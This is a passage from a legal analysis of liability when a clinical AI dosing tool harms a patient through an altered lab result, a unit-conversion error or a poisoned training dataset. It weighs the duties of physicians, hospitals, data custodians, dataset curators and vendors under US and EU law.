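That calculation seems to favor checking every order for a dangerous drug, but P is a guess, because nobody knows how often a feed delivers a false result that looks normal. A physician who approves 30 such orders a day would also spend half an hour on these checks, time that other patients need, while software could make the same comparison almost for free. The case for checking is stronger when there is a warning sign, such as a sudden apparent drop in a patient's creatinine. If even one in 1,000 such patients would suffer this injury without a check, the expected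 loss is $2,000, and the check still costs $4. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and Berz calls the weighing of risk against burden a framework for judgment, not a formula, but it explains why courts require more checking when something looks wrong.

A physician who uses an AI system must also decide how far to trust its recommendation. Price and colleagues think courts are unlikely ever to require blind deference, for example to an AI that recommends a very high dose of thalidomide for a pregnant patient with mild nausea. They leave open whether physicians must also look into how a system was developed and tested, given that many can't examine its reasoning.

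Berz argues that doctors should have a duty to rely on an AI system only if their institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge its advice. They would need information about the tool before the hospital adopts it and an explanation with each recommendation afterward. For the dosing tool, this would be a reason to show the creatinine value it used, when the sample was taken and the previous result. A physician who sees only "full dose" cannot spot a false input, and it would be harsh to blame them for missing it.

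### The altered-result case with and without a warning

Suppose first that the patient's chart shows a creatinine of 3.0 from three days earlier, next to the new 1.0. The physician reads the screen and approves the full dose without comment.

A kidney specialist could testify for the patient that a two-thirds fall in creatinine in three days is unusual, and that a competent physician would have called the laboratory or ordered another test before giving a full dose of this drug. The call would have revealed the true result. The defense would answer that creatinine can fall this fast when kidneys recover after a blockage is cleared or a dehydrated patient gets fluids, or when a patient has dialysis. That answer works only if the chart contains such an explanation. Otherwise, the patient has a strong case, and the physician's position resembles that of the senior doctor in *Wilsher*, who had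 access to an X-ray that showed the error.

The software's layout could still affect whether the physician is at fault. Missing a previous result shown in large type beside the new one would be hard to excuse. If finding it meant opening two more screens, experts might disagree about whether competent colleagues would have looked. The physician's notes also matter. A line such as "creatinine improved after fluids, full dose appropriate" would show that the physician noticed the change and thought about it, though the reasoning would have to fit the patient.

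Now suppose the patient is new to the hospital, has no earlier result on file and shows no sign of kidney disease. The Barcelona study of trend checks found that earlier results are often missing. The physician sees a normal number and a dose that fits it. Unless someone had warned of a problem with the feed, the physician would probably not be negligent. The patient's best argument, taken from *Helling*, is that a quick look at the laboratory's system takes so little effort that the profession should make it routine. Few courts have accepted that kind of argument against a doctor, and it is weaker here than in *Helling* because the vendor or the hospital could have automated the comparison.

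The unit-error variant gives the same result for the physician, who sees the same false 1.0 whether an intruder or a technician produced it.

The physician is more likely to be liable in the poisoned-model variant, because the tool received the correct creatinine of 3.0 and still recommended a full dose. Any physician who prescribes this drug should know that severe kidney impairment calls for a smaller one. The attack was more sophisticated, and the vendor might have struggled to find it, but the physician could easily have seen the mistake at the bedside. This is close to the thalidomide example, and under the approach that Price and colleagues describe, the physician would probably be liable for following advice that fell below the standard of care.

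*Sampson*, the Alabama heart-screening case, also fits this pattern, because the patient's family history gave the physicians a reason to look beyond the program's "normal" result.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Most malpractice cases never reach a jury, but lawyers settle them partly by predicting what a jury would do. Several experiments have asked members of the public to judge invented cases in which a physician used AI.

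In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every case. Participants were fairly lenient toward physicians who followed the AI, even when it had wrongly recommended nonstandard care. According to Price and colleagues, they tended to judge physicians reasonable if they followed either standard practice or the AI. Existing law is less lenient and would probably impose liability for the nonstandard treatment.

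Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which the AI is right and the doctor is wrong. In their 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a summary by AZmed, which sells radiology AI, describes five versions of each case that differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether its finding matched the radiologist's. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

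2 Minute Medicine reports that participants were less likely to side with the patient when they were also told the AI's false discovery rate (the share of its alarms that are mistaken) or its false omission rate (the share of its all-clear results that are mistaken). This makes sense, because a radiologist who dismisses an alarm looks reckless if jurors assume the AI is nearly always right, and much less so if they know that many of its alarms are false. If the AI also missed the abnormality and is known to miss very few, jurors may conclude that the scan was hard to read.

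The team's follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, looked at how radiologists used the AI. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. One group read that the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, and the other read that it was twice. The wrong conclusion and the injury were the same for both groups. Nearly 75% of the first group said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of the second. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 11 points either way, so a second look probably reduces blame, but by an uncertain amount.

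Many European courts rely on experts they appoint instead of a jury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial designed to test whether the leniency toward doctors who follow AI extends to such systems. Experts may give less weight than jurors to a computer's agreement alone, since they know what else the doctor could have checked.

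None of the American experiments involved corrupted data. The AI and the radiologist each had the true scan, so when they agreed, they gave two opinions on real evidence. In the altered-result case, the tool and the physician both relied on the same false result of 1.0, so their agreement is not evidence that the dose was safe. Jurors might miss that distinction and treat the tool's recommendation as independent support for the physician, who would then benefit as the physicians in the 2021 experiment did.

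The same problem affects double-checking. A radiologist who looks at a genuine scan twice has a second chance to see the bleed, but a physician who rereads the altered result will see 1.0 again. Jurors may still reward the second look because it appears careful, but only a comparison with the laboratory's record would have protected the patient. A hospital that designed its procedures around the 2026 findings alone could lower its physicians' legal risk without making the dosing safer.

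Error rates could mislead jurors too. Vendors usually measure them on clean data, so they don't cover tampered inputs or hidden backdoors. A low published error rate would help the physician argue that trusting the tool was reasonable, even though it doesn't measure the security of the data feed.

The physician would be most exposed to the effect that Bernstein and colleagues found in 2025 if the dosing tool had a trend check and the physician dismissed its alarm. Jurors would hear that the software had correctly warned of a suspicious fall in creatinine and that the physician had overridden it. The physician's lawyer would want them to know how many such alarms are false. In the earlier example of mislabeled samples, about 92% were.

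Hindsight makes the defense harder. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and jurors can see it. At trial, the patient's lawyer would put the laboratory's 3.0 beside the tool's 1.0, and the error would look glaring, even though the physician saw only one of those numbers.

These experiments measure how individuals react to short written cases. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate before voting, so the percentages are poor predictions of a verdict. The comparisons between versions of a case are more useful, because the participants in each experiment read nearly identical facts.

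### The AMA's framework and the proposed shield

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published its framework dividing responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also criticizes contract terms that shift a vendor's liability onto its customers. The framework has no separate category for data custodians such as the records company in the altered-result case, even though the false number came from the feed that company ran.

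In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws that would go further by shielding physicians who use AI products as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants injured patients to seek compensation from manufacturers and vendors instead of suing the physician for malpractice. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular AI product, the AMA would hold that organization responsible for harmful errors. The AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance.

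These proposals assign responsibility according to who can prevent the harm. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that this is often the developer, the software vendor, the implementer or the buyer, and that putting all the liability on the end user "seems misguided." Economists similarly argue that liability works best when it falls on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. In the version of the altered-result case with no warning sign, the physician is clearly not that party. The vendor could have required signed results, the records company could have secured the feed, and the hospital could have insisted on both.

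The same principle counts against the physician when the chart shows an earlier 3.0. By then the intruder had already beaten every technical safeguard, and calling the laboratory was the easiest remaining way to prevent the injury. Legal protection that also applied in this case would protect a doctor who could easily have prevented the harm.

Much would depend on the words "as intended". If the tool's instructions require the physician to compare each recommendation with the patient's chart, a physician who skips that step has not used it as intended and would lose the protection. Vendors would then have a reason to require many checks, many of them unrealistic on a busy ward, so that the protection seldom applied. If the instructions require only a click to approve, the protection could cover physicians who barely read the screen.

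Negligence law already protects a physician who had no reason to doubt the data. In such a case, the liability shield would mainly help by letting a judge dismiss the claim early. Without it, the physician might win only after years of litigation and expert testimony, and some physicians would settle claims they could have defeated. Early dismissal might make physicians more willing to use tools that help patients.

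The main objection to a shield is that it would weaken physicians' incentive to stop a bad recommendation before it reaches the patient, when they are often the last people who can. Berz does not discuss the AMA's proposal but shares part of this concern. She would shift some of the burden to the institutions that design and approve AI systems, while keeping the clinician legally accountable for the decision. Otherwise, she warns, real authority could pass from clinicians to opaque systems shaped by commercial incentives. Price and colleagues describe a related worry, raised by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, that doctors who always defer to AI will lose the skill to notice when it is wrong, but consider this unlikely for now because the law still protects doctors who practice without AI.

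The value of a physician's final check depends on what the physician can see. The threat of a lawsuit would not have helped the physicians who overlooked the missing diagnoses in the discharge-letter experiment, because nothing in the text showed that anything was missing. It also would not help a physician who sees only a single, normal-looking creatinine value. Physician liability is most useful in cases like the poisoned-model variant, where the true creatinine of 3.0 appears alongside the dangerous dose and a moment's attention would prevent the injury.

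This suggests a narrower shield that would protect physicians only when nothing available to them gave a reason for doubt. Physicians would still have an incentive to check where checking can work. The narrower shield would prevent less litigation than the AMA hopes, because the parties would still argue about what counted as a warning.

Any shield would also affect whom the patient can sue. In *Sampson*, the negligence claim against the developer had already failed, so if a statute had protected the physicians, the family might have had nobody left to hold responsible. This is presumably why the AMA pairs its shield with liability and insurance requirements for AI companies. A hospital's vicarious liability depends on a wrong by its employee, so a law that protected an employed physician could also protect the hospital as employer, unless the legislature provided otherwise. The patient would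 then have to prove that the hospital itself had been careless.

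## What hospitals and data custodians owe the patient

The hospital in the altered-result case chose the dosing tool, had it connected to the laboratory and decided how closely to monitor it. It also kept the patient's data and hired the records company that carried the result. Different rules apply to using a tool and to keeping data, and the rules on keeping data also bind laboratories, records companies and dataset curators that never treat anyone.

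### The hospital's responsibility for its staff and its tools

A hospital's vicarious liability covers all its employees, including nurses and the technicians who set up data feeds. If the technician who entered the wrong conversion factor in the unit-error variant worked for the hospital, the patient could sue the hospital for that mistake without blaming any clinician. If the technician worked for the records company, that company would be liable as the employer.

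Most states also recognize corporate negligence, a doctrine under which a hospital owes some duties directly to its patients. The usual starting point is the Illinois case *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). A young football player lost part of a leg after a doctor set it in a cast that was too tight and the staff failed to act on signs of poor circulation. The court allowed the jury to consider accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of what the hospital should have done. A patient today could use a hospital's cybersecurity policy in the same way.

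In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court listed four such duties. A hospital must use reasonable care to maintain safe facilities and equipment, select competent physicians, oversee the people who practice medicine there, and adopt and enforce adequate rules. The patient must also show that the hospital knew or should have known about the problem that caused the harm. A dosing tool and its data feed can fairly easily be classed as equipment, so a hospital that connects them badly or ignores a needed update could breach the first duty.

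The duty to select competent physicians applies less readily to choosing software. Hospitals must check a doctor's record before admitting the doctor to the medical staff, and they usually review it every two years. A patient could argue that a hospital should similarly investigate an AI tool's past errors and certification, and repeat the review periodically. Courts may find this comparison strained. They also judge a hospital by what the average hospital does, and hospitals do not yet have a usual way to vet AI. Courts are even less likely to require hospitals to supervise each AI recommendation as it appears, since they have rarely required hospitals to supervise doctors' daily treatment decisions.

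*Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996) is a better guide to how much a hospital must investigate. A patient sued a New Mexico hospital over artificial jaw joints that a physician had selected. The state's court of appeals refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for the implants' design but left open a claim that the hospital had negligently failed to investigate their safety. The judges thought a duty to investigate would be unwise if it was expensive and only duplicated the work of the FDA, which has far more data than any one hospital. But if federal law already required the hospital to investigate, they saw little reason to excuse a careless investigation.

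By that reasoning, the hospital in the poisoned-model variant probably had no duty to search the vendor's training data for planted records. The search would have been expensive and unlikely to succeed. The case for checking the data feed is much stronger because the feed exists only at this hospital, so a check would not duplicate the FDA's work. Federal law also requires hospitals to protect the integrity of patient data.

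### Monitoring after installation

In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), the law professor Michelle Mello advises hospitals to ask how likely a tool's output is to be wrong and how wrong it might be, then monitor the riskiest tools most closely. A tool that recommends blood thinner doses would be among the riskiest. Mello also advises hospitals to record which model version and software package they are using. Hospitals should also record each number the tool received and when, because otherwise it may be impossible to tell whether an error came from the model or from corrupted data.

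Monitoring is better at catching errors that affect every result than a change to a single result. In the unit-error variant, every creatinine result reaches the tool at about a third of its true value, so the average falls by two-thirds on the day the feed goes live, a drop that anyone looking at a chart of daily averages would notice. The intruder in the altered-result case changed one result by 2.0 milligrams per deciliter. In a hospital that runs 100 creatinine tests a day, that moves the average by only 0.02 milligrams per deciliter, too little for anyone to notice.

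The extent and duration of the corruption affect what the hospital "should have known" under *Thompson*. A hospital that ran a faulty feed for six months without checking the data would struggle to argue that it could not have known about the fault. That argument would be much more credible for a single altered result, unless the hospital had ignored an earlier warning about the feed's security.

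Mello also asks whether hospitals should tell patients that they use particular AI tools. A patient who was not told may add a claim for lack of informed consent to the malpractice claim. In the altered-result case, the consent claim would be harder to win because most patients would probably have accepted a dose that both the software and the physician recommended.

### The European duty to provide relevant input data

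Article 26 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for "deployers", the Act's term for organizations that use an AI system in their work. A hospital that deploys a high-risk system must ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also use the system according to its instructions, monitor how the system works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

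According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device that must pass an assessment by an outside body. Software that recommends drug doses would normally qualify.

Article 26 only partly fits the altered-result case. A creatinine result is relevant to the dose even when the number is false, and "representative" makes more sense for a collection of data than for one patient's test. A hospital could also argue that it didn't control data from another company's feed. The patient would answer that the hospital chose the company and could have required signed results. The duty to monitor would probably be more useful to a patient harmed by the unit error, which affects every result.

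Hospitals do not have to comply with Article 26 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. For AI embedded in regulated products, the rules were due to start on August 2, 2027. They now start on August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products.

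For medical devices, the duty may never take effect. The omnibus kept them in the high-risk category, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains. But the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt them from all but a few provisions of the Act, according to Hogan Lovells. On December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee voted on that proposal, part of a wider reform of medical device law, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept it. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organizations whose members have a commercial interest in more testing, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final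 text.

The amended Article 4 already requires hospitals to take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI. The original text was stricter and required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. Neither article entitles an injured patient to compensation. The patient would have to sue under national law, and a judge might treat a breach of the AI Act as evidence of carelessness.

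### The duty to secure stored data

In the best-known American precedent on securing data, employees, not patients, sued a hospital system. Thieves had broken into the computers of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), taken personal and financial information on all 62,000 current and former employees, and used some of it to file fraudulent tax returns. UPMC had required its employees to supply the information, and they alleged that it had stored the data without proper encryption, firewalls or authentication.

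Two lower courts rejected the UPMC employees' negligence claim. The trial judge feared that hundreds of thousands of lawsuits could follow and saw no generally accepted standard for judging a company's data security. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania disagreed in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). It said it was applying an existing duty, which requires anyone whose own conduct puts others at risk to take reasonable care to protect them. The employees said UPMC had created such a risk by collecting their data and storing it on an internet-accessible system without adequate security.

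UPMC argued that the thieves were to blame. The justices answered that the crime did not remove UPMC's duty, because a criminal might be expected to take advantage of security this weak. Ropes & Gray (2019) describes the decision as the first by a state supreme court to formally recognize such a duty.

The court decided only whether the suit could continue, so it had to assume that the employees' allegations were true. The thieves in that case stole data without changing it, but the court's reasoning applies just as well to altered data. A records company that sends laboratory results over the internet creates a risk that someone will change them, and a changed result is far more dangerous than a stolen one to a patient about to receive a blood thinner.

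The relationship between the parties is a more serious difference. UPMC demanded the data directly from its employees, while the records company in the altered-result case has a contract only with the hospital. Under Section 324A of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a company that provides a service to a customer can be liable for physical harm to someone else if it should have recognized that the service was necessary to protect that person. The patient must show one further fact, such as that the company's carelessness increased the danger or that the hospital relied on the service. This hospital relied on the records company to deliver its laboratory results intact.

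The records company would cite the antibiotic-overdose case, in which a software firm had no duty to add safeguards. The patient could reply that the software firm had never offered those safeguards, while the records company had agreed to deliver laboratory results and delivered a false one.

### Why bodily injury makes the claim easier

The economic-loss rule, which bars negligence claims for purely financial harm, is an obstacle to many data-breach suits. The rule exists partly because a careless act can cause financial loss to an almost unlimited number of people. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court allowed the UPMC employees to sue because the duty to protect their data did not come from a contract. Business groups supporting UPMC told the court that most states apply the rule broadly.

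The patient in the altered-result case doesn't need Pennsylvania's more generous version of the economic loss rule. Even the version UPMC favored barred recovery only for economic losses "unaccompanied by physical injury or property damage." The patient's medical bills, future care and lost earnings result from the bleed, which is a physical injury, so the rule bars none of the $2,000,000.

The hospital would be in a weaker position to recover its own costs. If it spent $300,000 rechecking other patients' results after the intrusion, that would be a purely financial loss, so in most states the hospital would have to rely on its contract with the records company.

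### False information that leads to physical harm

Section 311 of the same restatement may suit the altered-result case better than a rule about stolen data. Under it, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm caused when another person reasonably relies on it. The victim can be the person who relied on the information or a third person whom the speaker should have expected to be in danger. The speaker can be careless in checking the information or in communicating it.

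The California Supreme Court applied this principle in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). A school administrator's former employers had written him glowing references that didn't mention earlier complaints of sexual misconduct. A student at his next school alleged that he had molested her. She had never seen the letters, but her school had relied on them when hiring him, so the court allowed her to sue the school districts whose officials wrote them.

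A patient is in a similar position, since patients seldom see the data that determines their treatment. The laboratory measured creatinine correctly, but the records company communicated a false result, and the physician relied on it. The company should have expected that a wrong kidney result could endanger the patient. The claim still requires that the company was careless, so it would have a good defense if it had sound security and an unusually skilled intruder got through.

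Section 311 dates from 1965 and rests on the assumption that one person informs another. The altered-result case fits that assumption because the physician saw the 1.0 on the screen. In the poisoned-model variant, the model may have learned from the planted records before anyone read them. A court would then have to decide whether the vendor "relied" on information that only its software had processed.

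### American rules on data integrity

The Security Rule issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) says hospitals must adopt policies and procedures to protect electronic health information from improper alteration or destruction. Companies that handle the data on a hospital's behalf have the same duty. Federal guidance on the rule recognizes that staff can damage data by accident, so the unit-error variant could raise a HIPAA problem even though nobody broke into the system.

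The Security Rule also calls for measures to ensure that nobody can improperly modify data in transit without detection, which digital signatures are designed to do. This part of the rule is "addressable", meaning that an organization can decline to adopt a measure that would not be reasonable and appropriate for it. The organization must document its reasons and use an equivalent alternative if that is reasonable. In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed making nearly all addressable measures mandatory. If a records company sent unsigned results and never documented why, the patient's lawyer would have useful evidence.

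Courts have consistently held that patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself, as in the federal appeals case *Acara v. Banks* (2006). Federal regulators and state attorneys general enforce it instead. In some states, though, a patient can use HIPAA's rules to support an ordinary negligence suit. In *Byrne v. Avery Center for Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2014), a woman sued a clinic that had released her medical records without telling her, and the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the rules could help show what reasonable care required. The patient in the antibiotic case lost partly for lack of a specific standard, and HIPAA's Security Rule could provide one in a case about corrupted data.

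Laboratories have a more specific duty. Separate federal regulations, issued under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, require them to have a system that ensures test results are sent accurately and reliably from the point of data entry to their "final report destination." The laboratory in the altered-result case therefore can't defend itself simply by showing that its own copy still contains the 3.0. But it could argue that the destination is the patient's medical record, and that it isn't responsible for a dosing tool connected through another company's feed.

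### Compensation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives patients the direct claim that HIPAA lacks. If the altered-result case had happened in a European hospital, Article 32 would have required both the hospital and the records company to provide security appropriate to the risk. The article covers integrity as well as confidentiality and lists accidental or unlawful alteration among the risks to consider.

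Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage caused by an infringement of the regulation. Most well-known cases concern distress or loss of control over data. The regulation's preamble also mentions physical damage, so a bleed caused by an altered test result should count as damage.

In *VB v. Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), hackers had stolen data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The European Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. It also held that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate, and that the involvement of criminals did not automatically excuse the agency. To avoid paying compensation, an organization must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

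This would help the patient considerably. In an American negligence suit, the patient has to find out how the intruder got in and persuade a jury that the defendant should have prevented it, whereas in Europe the hospital would have to justify its security. The patient would still have to prove that the altered result caused the bleed. The records company, which processes data on the hospital's behalf, is liable under Article 82 only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, such as the one in Article 32, or went against the hospital's instructions.

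The unit-error variant also fits the GDPR reasonably well, because the regulation requires personal data to be accurate and Article 32 covers accidents. The poisoned-model variant fits poorly, because the injured patient's own result reached the tool unchanged, and the planted records are probably not personal data if they describe invented patients.

### Dataset curators who never meet the patient

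In the poisoned-model variant, the curator published a dataset, a vendor trained a model on it, a hospital bought the tool, and a physician approved a dose before the patient was hurt. The curator may never have heard of the vendor or the hospital. American courts could find that the curator owed the patient no duty because so many steps separated them, although that alone does not decide the question.

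Pennsylvania courts decide whether to create a new duty by weighing the five factors in *Althaus v. Cohen* (2000): the relationship between the parties, the social value of the defendant's conduct, the nature and foreseeability of the risk, the consequences of imposing a duty, and the public interest. The curator has almost no relationship with the patient, and free medical datasets are valuable to research. A volunteer group that could face a $2,000,000 claim might stop publishing them. Foreseeability favors the patient most, since researchers showed in 2018 that poisoned records could change warfarin doses.

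The patient would rather avoid this test and argue, as the UPMC employees did, that the case falls under the existing duty of people whose conduct creates a risk. That argument would be stronger if the curator had let anonymous contributors add dosing records without review, and weaker if the curator had checked contributions sensibly and the attacker had produced convincing fakes.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) favors the curator. Two people became critically ill after relying on a guidebook to choose wild mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher, which had not written or edited the book, had no duty to investigate its accuracy. A website that only hosts other people's datasets resembles that publisher, but a curator who selects, cleans and labels the records has more influence over their accuracy, which makes the comparison harder.

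A curator most plausibly owes patients a duty when it has done more than publish the records, for example by advertising them as checked by physicians when nobody had checked them, or by leaving them online without a warning after learning that some were false. A company that sells records to a vendor for the stated purpose of training a dosing tool also knows roughly who will be at risk, since the tool will be used on patients who receive those drugs. A "research use only" label would help a curator argue that treating patients with the resulting tool was not an expected use, though less so if the curator knew that vendors routinely ignored it.

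### Practice Fusion and Illumina

Governments can penalize a company for unsafe data or software without waiting for an injured patient to sue. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes a settlement with Practice Fusion, a San Francisco electronic health records company. According to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020), Practice Fusion solicited and received nearly $1 million from an opioid company to create an alert that prompted doctors to prescribe the opioid company's extended-release drugs. The case was the department's first criminal action against an electronic health records company.

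Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations* reports that drug companies helped set the criteria for when doctors would see Practice Fusion's alerts, and that the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks. According to the Department of Justice, it agreed to pay over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. It also signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the company keeps its promises.

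The scheme worked even if every patient's record was accurate, because the corruption was in the rules for giving advice. That makes it closer to the poisoned-model variant than to the altered result, although Practice Fusion took part willingly and was not attacked. A doctor who saw one of these alerts would have had trouble telling that a drug company had paid for it.

The Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes a 2025 settlement over gene-sequencing systems sold to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023. The government alleged that the systems' software had cybersecurity vulnerabilities, that Illumina lacked an adequate program to find and fix them, and that the company had falsely claimed to follow recognized security standards. Illumina settled without any finding of liability.

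Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, started the case under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money. She received $1.9 million of the settlement. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc* explains that the government contended the claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred.

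Under the same theory, a records company could be sued for selling an insecure feed to a veterans' hospital while claiming that the feed met a federal security standard, even before any patient received a wrong dose. An employee who knew about the weakness would have a financial reason to report it. The money would go to the government and the whistleblower, so an injured patient would still need a separate negligence or product liability claim.

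### Hospital and custodian liability in the three versions

In the altered-result case, the records company's liability depends largely on how the intruder got into the feed. If the company left an administrator's account protected only by a default password, the patient would have a strong claim against it under the reasoning in *Dittman*. If the intruder used a previously unknown software flaw, the company might have taken reasonable care and still failed to prevent the intrusion. Even then, the patient could still ask why the company had not digitally signed the results.

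The patient would argue that the hospital, as user of the tool, should have required signatures or an automatic comparison with the laboratory's own record. Suppose the comparison would have cost $50,000 a year. Under the *Carroll Towing* formula, it would be worthwhile if it prevented more than one $2,000,000 injury every 40 years. A large hospital that gives this drug to thousands of patients might well meet that threshold, though the probability is again a guess. The hospital would defend itself by showing that few others made such comparisons, which would be a strong defense in some states.

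The laboratory is harder to blame because it measured the creatinine correctly and kept the true result. But if the hospital runs the laboratory, the patient can argue that the same organization produced the result, chose how to send it and chose the tool that received it. The hospital could not then defend itself by saying that each department had done its own part properly.

The patient has a simpler case in the unit-error variant and does not have to prove anything about hackers or security standards. A technician could have sent one known result through the new feed and seen within a few minutes that 3.0 had become 1.0. The technician's employer would find it hard to explain why nobody did this. If the records company set up the feed, the hospital could still be negligent for putting it into use without its own acceptance test, or for failing to notice afterward that every patient's creatinine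 reading had fallen by two-thirds.

In the poisoned-model variant, the custodians of the patient's own data did nothing wrong, because the correct 3.0 reached the tool. The patient's most promising claim is against the hospital as the physician's employer, since the physician approved a full dose with the correct result in view. The hospital may also have been negligent itself. Before installing the tool, its pharmacists could have entered a dozen invented patients, some with failing kidneys, and checked the recommended doses. This test would have revealed the dangerous dose, though not the planted records. Anyone seeking to recover from the dataset's curator would first have to identify the dataset, which could require the vendor's training records, and then persuade a court to recognize a duty that no American court has clearly imposed.

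## Vendor liability in the United States

The dosing tool in the altered-result case calculated correctly but accepted a false number without checking its source. The patient's claim against the vendor would depend on that omission.

A negligence claim would face the obstacles that defeated earlier plaintiffs. The patient in the antibiotic case could not show that the software firm owed any duty, and in *Sampson* the developer's license left final decisions to the physicians. Strict product liability is more attractive because the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, but the patient must still show that the tool is a product, that it was defective when the vendor supplied it, and that the defect caused the bleed.

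### Books, charts and software

Whether software counts as a product depends on the state. Reutiman (2012) notes in *Defective Information* that the American Law Institute's third restatement of tort law defines a product as "tangible personal property," and that a few legislatures have written their own definitions. Maryland's requires "a tangible article," and Idaho's covers "any object possessing intrinsic value" that a maker can deliver. A cloud-based dosing tool may fall outside these definitions because a hospital that subscribes to it receives no object.

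Vendors can cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the mushroom-guide case, in which the court rejected both the strict liability and negligence claims. Judge Sneed distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas, which are not. He feared that people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for resulting injuries no matter how careful they had been. The readers proposed limiting strict liability to how-to books about dangerous activities, but Sneed thought courts could not draw that line reliably.

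The readers had a better argument in a series of cases that treated aviation charts as products. Sneed accepted those cases and compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly. He considered the mushroom guide more like a book about how to use a compass. He added that "computer software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also count as a product.

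That remark did not decide the case, so it does not bind later courts. It also helps patients harmed by a poisoned model more than those harmed by an altered result. The poisoned model does not produce what the vendor designed it to produce, a safe dose for a patient with failing kidneys. In the altered-result case, the tool gave the answer it was designed to give for a value of 1.0. The patient would have to argue that the vendor designed the tool to recommend safe doses for real patients, and not merely to turn numbers into doses.

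### *Brocklesby v. United States*

On September 8, 1973, a World Airways plane flew into a mountain near Cold Bay, Alaska, killing all six crew members. The pilot was using a chart from Jeppesen, a private publisher, that showed how to approach the airport by instruments. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had written the approach procedure, and Jeppesen had turned it into a chart. The plaintiffs, who included the airline and the crew's surviving relatives, sued both the government and Jeppesen.

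Jeppesen argued that somebody else had supplied the faulty data, which is the argument a dosing-tool vendor would make today. It also argued that a chart was not a product, and that it was unfair to hold a publisher strictly liable for accurately repeating a government regulation. The jury considered negligence, breach of warranty and strict liability, and found against Jeppesen. The federal appeals court rejected Jeppesen's arguments in an opinion by Judge Beezer (1985).

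According to *Spatial Products* (2008), a summary of the case, the court relied partly on Jeppesen's production manual. The manual required employees to research each procedure "to determine its validity and completeness," so Jeppesen could have spotted the error and asked the government to correct it. Jeppesen had also converted the government's text into a picture, rather than just repeating it, and represented that the picture contained all the necessary information.

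In *Exploitation of Intellectual Property by Electronic Chartmakers*, Obloy and Sharetts-Sullivan call the decision "sobering to say the least." Both worked for the Defense Mapping Agency, which made charts for the US military. They note that the court recognized Jeppesen's right to seek reimbursement from the government, and that Congress later passed a law to protect chart makers.

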